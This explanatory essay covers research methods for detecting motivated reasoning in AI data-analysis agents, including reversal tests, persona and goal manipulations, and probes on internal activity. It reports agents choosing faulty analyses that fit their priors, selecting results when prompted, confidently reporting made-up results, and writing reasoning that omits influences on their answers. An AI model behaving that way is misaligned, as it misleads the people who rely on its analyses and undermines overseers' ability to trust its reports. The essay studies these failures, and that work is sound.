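The number of questions matters more than the number of runs per question. If the effect of the goal varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating the average to within 3 points takes about 170 questions, however often the researcher repeats each one.

A capable model may detect that the messages are uninformative and answer 50 percent every time. That would show that it can solve the puzzle, but not that it interprets ordinary evidence fairly. The researcher should therefore also give it a vague report about the station and ask for the probability that the figure exceeds a fixed number, such as 40,000. This question has no correct answer, but because a coin toss assigned the goals, a consistent difference in answers between the goals would still show that the goal had changed the answer.

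## Examining how AI agents reach a conclusion

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by reading files, writing code and running it. An agent that analyses data makes many choices before it answers, such as which variables to control for and when to stop, and a motive could affect any of them. Researchers can save every command an agent runs and compare how each agent reached its conclusion, whereas they rarely see these choices when people make them.

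### The same data under three labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang gave four agents identical data under different labels. In one task, the agents used 20,000 invented health records to judge whether an exposure causes throat cancer, with the exposure labeled as COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol, or an unnamed "Exposure X". In another, they judged whether manipulation had shifted the margin of an election in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country by more than half a percentage point. In the last, they judged whether an attack in 2028 would probably succeed, with China attacking Taiwan, Turkey attacking Cyprus, or one unnamed state attacking another. Yang made ten versions of each dataset and ran every agent five times on each version under each label, for 1,800 runs in all.

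Yang measured the agents' priors separately. In each domain, every agent chose the more likely of two claims 162 times, across three pairs of claims, both orders, nine wordings of the question and three wordings of the claims. All four agents ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination as the least likely. These choices give a reliable ranking, but they don't measure how probable an agent thinks each claim is.

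The agents' conclusions mostly followed these rankings. In the main cancer dataset, the exposure was harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that it was 84 percentage points more often when the exposure was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers hardly depended on the label in the cancer and military tasks, but they did depend on it in the election task.

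Different answers for alcohol and vaccination aren't yet a sign of a motive. The prompt asked for the agent's best causal interpretation, so knowledge from outside the dataset was relevant. Suppose that before seeing the data, an agent gives a 95 percent chance that alcohol causes this cancer and a 1 percent chance that vaccination does, and that the data have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of harm in both cases. The probability for vaccination should rise only to 17 percent, so the agent should answer "yes" for alcohol and "no" for vaccination, although it gave the data the same weight both times.

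### The reversal test

Yang looked for something more than a prior by examining which analyses the agents chose. The records included how often people saw a doctor and how many medications they took after the exposure. An analyst estimating the total effect of an exposure should normally not control for anything the exposure may have changed. If an exposure makes people ill and they then see doctors more often, comparing only people with the same number of visits can hide part of the harm.

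In the main dataset, the correct analysis gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning that exposure raises the odds of cancer by about 80 to 90 percent. Controlling for the later visits and medications shrinks this estimate and can hide the harm entirely. Yang then built a second dataset, used in 600 further runs, in which the exposure had no effect but the same faulty control made it look harmful.

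The faulty analysis therefore supports the agents' prior about vaccination in the harm dataset and their prior about alcohol in the no-harm dataset. An agent that chooses analyses to protect its priors should use the faulty analysis in those two cases and not in the other two. The table gives the percentage of runs that used the faulty analysis, first for alcohol and then for vaccination. Each percentage is based on 50 runs.

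| Agent | Preferred it, harm dataset | Preferred it, no-harm dataset | Ran it last, harm dataset | Ran it last, no-harm dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 / 66 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 52 | 8 / 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 / 8 | 12 / 0 | 4 / 10 | 20 / 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 / 72 | 20 / 0 | 4 / 52 | 22 / 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 | 2 / 12 |

Only GLM-5.2's preferences clearly reversed. Gemini's also changed direction, but that result is based on four runs in one dataset and six in the other. Claude's 60-point difference disappeared in the no-harm dataset but did not reverse. The pattern is more consistent in the last analysis each agent ran, where every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol showed a reversal.

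The agents also worked longer when the correct analysis contradicted their priors, at least in the harm dataset. After first running the correct analysis in that dataset, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands for vaccination and 1.1 more for alcohol. In the no-harm dataset, it ran 1.5 more for vaccination and 1.7 more for alcohol. Yang counts this as a reversal, but a difference of about a tenth of a command is very weak evidence.

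The choice of analysis also explains only part of the difference in conclusions. Gemini had a 70-point gap in the harm dataset but preferred the faulty analysis in only 8 percent of vaccination runs. In the no-harm dataset, Claude never preferred the faulty analysis but still concluded that alcohol was harmful in 24 percent of runs, compared with none for vaccination. Claude may have relied on what it already believed about alcohol.

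GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the faulty analysis under either of these labels. Yang judges from the model's written reasoning that it often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results fitted its priors. Despite this consistency, it wrongly found harm in the no-harm dataset in 26 percent of vaccination runs and 32 percent of alcohol runs. Ignoring priors is also not clearly desirable. It suits someone who wants to know what one dataset shows, but not someone who wants the most probable answer.

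### How an unbiased analyst could show the same reversal

The reversal test rules out one explanation based on prior beliefs. An agent might believe that people who see doctors often are more likely both to get vaccinated and to have a cancer found, which would give it a reason to control for doctor visits when the exposure was vaccination but not when it was alcohol. A fixed belief like this should produce the same difference between the labels in both datasets. But GLM-5.2 preferred the faulty analysis 32 points more often for vaccination than for alcohol in one dataset, and 20 points less often in the other.

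But an analyst who is unsure which analysis is correct has no reason to hold that view fixed. As Koehler argued about human scientists, an implausible result can be a good reason to doubt the method that produced it. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, sets out the Bayesian formula. Here a "model" is an account of how the data arise from the true state of the world:

weight of a model after the data ∝ prior weight × Σ P(state) × P(data given that state and model)

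The sum is the probability of the data under that model, given the analyst's prior beliefs about the world. The analyst then gives less weight to a model that made the data improbable.

Suppose an agent thinks the analyses with and without later visits are equally likely to be the correct one. It expects the correct analysis to give the right answer 90 percent of the time, and the faulty one to find harm half the time whatever the truth is. It believes there is a 95 percent chance that alcohol is harmful and a 5 percent chance that vaccination is.

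In the harm dataset, the analysis that leaves out later visits finds harm, and the one that controls for them finds none. For alcohol, if leaving out the visits is correct, that analysis had a 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent chance of finding harm. If controlling for them is correct, that analysis had a 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14 percent chance of finding no harm. In either case, the incorrect analysis had a one-half chance of giving the result it did, so that factor cancels. The agent should therefore give only a 14 percent chance that controlling for visits is correct. For vaccination, it should give 86 percent.

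| Label | Chance that controlling for later visits is correct, harm dataset | Same, no-harm dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 14% | 86% |
| Vaccination | 86% | 14% |

This agent doesn't want a particular result for either exposure and updates correctly, yet it shows a complete reversal. Because Yang required each agent to name a single preferred analysis, an 86 percent preference could look like certainty. The agent also has a good reason to keep working after a surprising result, so extra commands don't reveal a motive either.

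The agent can still make a mistake in its next step. A Bayesian would combine both analyses, which cancel out in this example and leave the probability that vaccination is harmful at 5 percent. An agent that picked the more plausible analysis and treated it as certainly correct would lower that probability to 0.6 percent. For alcohol, it would raise the probability from 95 to 99.4 percent. In both cases it would count its prior twice, as readers of the death penalty studies might.

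An agent that counts its prior twice fits Yang's definition of motivated reasoning, which requires only that an agent protect its prior. The experiment does not show whether any agent wanted vaccines to be safe.

A competent statistician wouldn't start at 50–50 on whether to include the later visits. If the agent began 95 percent sure that it should leave them out, the surprising vaccination result should lower that only to 76 percent, so it should still prefer the correct analysis. Researchers could therefore ask each agent, before it sees any results, which variables belong in the analysis and how sure it is. If an agent is 95 percent sure of the right answer under both labels and then prefers the faulty analysis in most vaccination runs, honest uncertainty about the method is no longer a good explanation for that preference.

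In a related test, Yang gave GLM-5.2 clearer instructions for the harm dataset. One version of the prompt stated that the aim was to estimate the total causal effect. Another also made it clearer that the visits and medications came after the exposure. The share of vaccination runs that found harm rose from 12 percent with the original prompt to 28 percent with the first version and 46 percent with the second, while the share for alcohol stayed at 100 percent. This is useful to anyone who delegates an analysis, but it doesn't show whether bias caused the difference between the two topics, because clearer instructions would make an unbiased agent more confident in the correct method and would also give a biased agent fewer excuses to avoid it.

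### Changing the goal and keeping the prior

Changing the label from alcohol to vaccination changes what an agent expects. To test whether the agent also favours the answer it wants, a researcher has to keep the label the same and change who gains from the answer.

Qiao did this with 193 students at Purdue University. The students saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A die roll determined the letter and a coin toss the cart. Students saw one ball and reported the probability that it came from an urn X. In most problems, a purple ball was evidence for X if it came from one cart and for Y if it came from the other. Both letters paid the same in one block of questions, while X paid about 13 cents more in the other, and nothing else changed.

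The extra payment raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 0.5 points among the more than 60 percent of students who seemed to weigh both carts as Bayes' rule requires, and 8.4 points among the roughly 17 percent who seemed to pick whichever cart fitted the ball best and ignore the other. Qiao had predicted this difference, because when someone relies on one model, a slight preference can change which model they choose and so change their belief a lot.

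The 8.4-point figure may be somewhat too high. Qiao sorted the students by their answers in the equal-pay block, and in seven of the nine problems, picking the best-fitting cart gives a lower probability for X than Bayes' rule does. Students placed in the best-fitting-cart group partly because they gave unusually low answers would tend to give higher answers in the other block, even if they didn't care which urn paid more.

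A version for agents could use Yang's datasets and call the exposure "Exposure X" in every run. The researcher would randomly assign the agent to work for a company that gains if X is harmful or one that gains if X is harmless. The agent's prior about X would be the same either way, so if it used the faulty analysis more often when that helped its client, the goal would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with alcohol and vaccination would show how much the goal matters compared with the prior. As in the profit-mandate study, the researcher would also have to ask the agent for a probability, since it might serve its client without changing its estimate.

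Two studies come close to comparing an expectation with a goal. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, running each agent 20 times under each prompt. One prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed it does and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. Another told the agent to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

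| Agent | Runs supporting the hypothesis, ordinary prompt | With the belief | With the instruction to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The instruction to select hardly changed Claude Code's statistical estimates, but it did change how Claude Code got from those estimates to a verdict. Half of its conclusions under the ordinary prompt quoted a rule it had set in advance for what would count as support, compared with only two of the 20 under the instruction to select. A researcher who compared only the estimates would have missed almost all of the effect.

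Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar contrast in nearly 5,000 runs on three other datasets. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect on how often agents supported it, compared with the effect of asking them to look for support. However, an instruction to look for support isn't quite the same as a wish for a particular conclusion, because an agent can follow the instruction and still judge the evidence to be weak.

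### Which analyses an agent tries and which it reports

In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, a stated belief had little effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) got much larger effects from personas, partly with the same survey data on immigration. They assigned agents opposing views on four questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one as its main finding. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposing personas was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

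Because the agents logged every analysis, Miao and colleagues could divide the gap into two parts. They attributed its growth between the first and tenth rounds to exploration, meaning which analyses the agents tried. They attributed to selection any further growth that occurred when the agents picked a final result.

Both parts depend on choices that look harmless on their own. On the immigration question, analyses based on the number of migrants arriving tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, while analyses based on the number already living in a country tended to find the opposite. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of using arrivals as agents with the anti-immigration persona. Across the four questions, 86 percent of the final analyses still passed a review by another AI, and most of the human experts approved 78 percent of a sample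 of 40.

The prompts may explain why personas mattered more for Miao and colleagues than for Alizadeh and colleagues. Miao's team told the agents to recall their perspective before every round and to choose one headline result out of 100. The two teams also used different models.

Like a persona defined by party, these personas combine a wish with an expectation. The anti-immigration persona wanted tougher laws and believed existing evidence showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. An agent that expected this result but had no wish for tougher laws could still find arrivals a less credible measure, because the results based on them seemed implausible.

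The logs have another use. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 immigration analyses that had passed review, and used them to measure how unusual any one reported result is. Their "m-value" is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high)

If researchers reported analyses drawn at random from this collection, 5 percent would have an m-value below 0.05. Among 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5 percent did. This suggests that the teams reported selectively, but the difference may also come from methods that the agents didn't use, since about a fifth of the human analyses belonged to families of statistical models that no agent had tried. An analysis can also give an unusual result because it is better than most, so a low m-value is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of what its author wanted.

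### Commands and explanations

A log usually contains both the code that an agent ran and the agent's own account of what it did, and the code is the better evidence. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which describes a system for mapping agents' analytical choices, reports measurable gaps between agents' code and their accounts. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents confidently reported results they had made up, and others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts later rejected a third of the main runs. It rejected more than half of the runs in which the prompt asked for confirmation and just over a fifth of the rest.

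Even an accurate record of the code an agent ran doesn't show why it made each choice. An agent that adds a control variable after a surprising result runs the same command whether it is checking the result or trying to get rid of it. Its written reasoning might show which it was doing, but models often leave out things that influenced them.

### Predicting rationalization from internal activity

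Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such influences inside the model. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured answer A. They labelled a run "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "aligned" if it gave the hinted answer in both versions, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. For most types of hint, they excluded runs in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

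They then trained probes, statistical classifiers that predict the label from the numbers a model computes internally. The probes could pick out motivated runs before the model had written any reasoning, scoring 65 to 82 percent depending on the model, dataset and type of hint. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated run above a randomly chosen run of another kind, so guessing would give 50 percent. These early probes distinguished motivated runs from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

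This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit an influence that is detectable in internal activity, but much weaker evidence about motives. "Motivated" here means only that the answer would have been different without the hint. A probe can tell a motivated run from an aligned one just by detecting whether the hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise have given.

Switching to the hinted answer can also be correct, since an expert's opinion is evidence, as a user's is. If a model rates B slightly more likely than A and is then given a reliable expert's choice of A, it should switch and mention the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin would still label the switch as motivated if the model didn't mention the expert.

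Mirtaheri and Belkin note that they don't yet know which features the probes rely on or whether those features cause the switch. They also haven't tested whether the results extend beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

A probe for directional motives would need labels from an experiment that changed the goal but not the evidence, such as the one with two companies and Exposure X. Mirtaheri and Belkin could label individual runs by comparing one run with the hint to one without, because they had each model always choose its most probable next token. Agents usually vary from run to run, which would make their runs harder to label. If an agent used the faulty analysis in 20 percent of runs with one client and 60 percent with the other, the goal would be responsible for at least two-thirds of the faulty runs for the second client, but the researcher couldn't tell which ones.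 The researcher could instead train the probe to predict how much the goal changes the agent's choices on a given dataset, then test it on goals and datasets not used in training to check that it wasn't just detecting the client's name.
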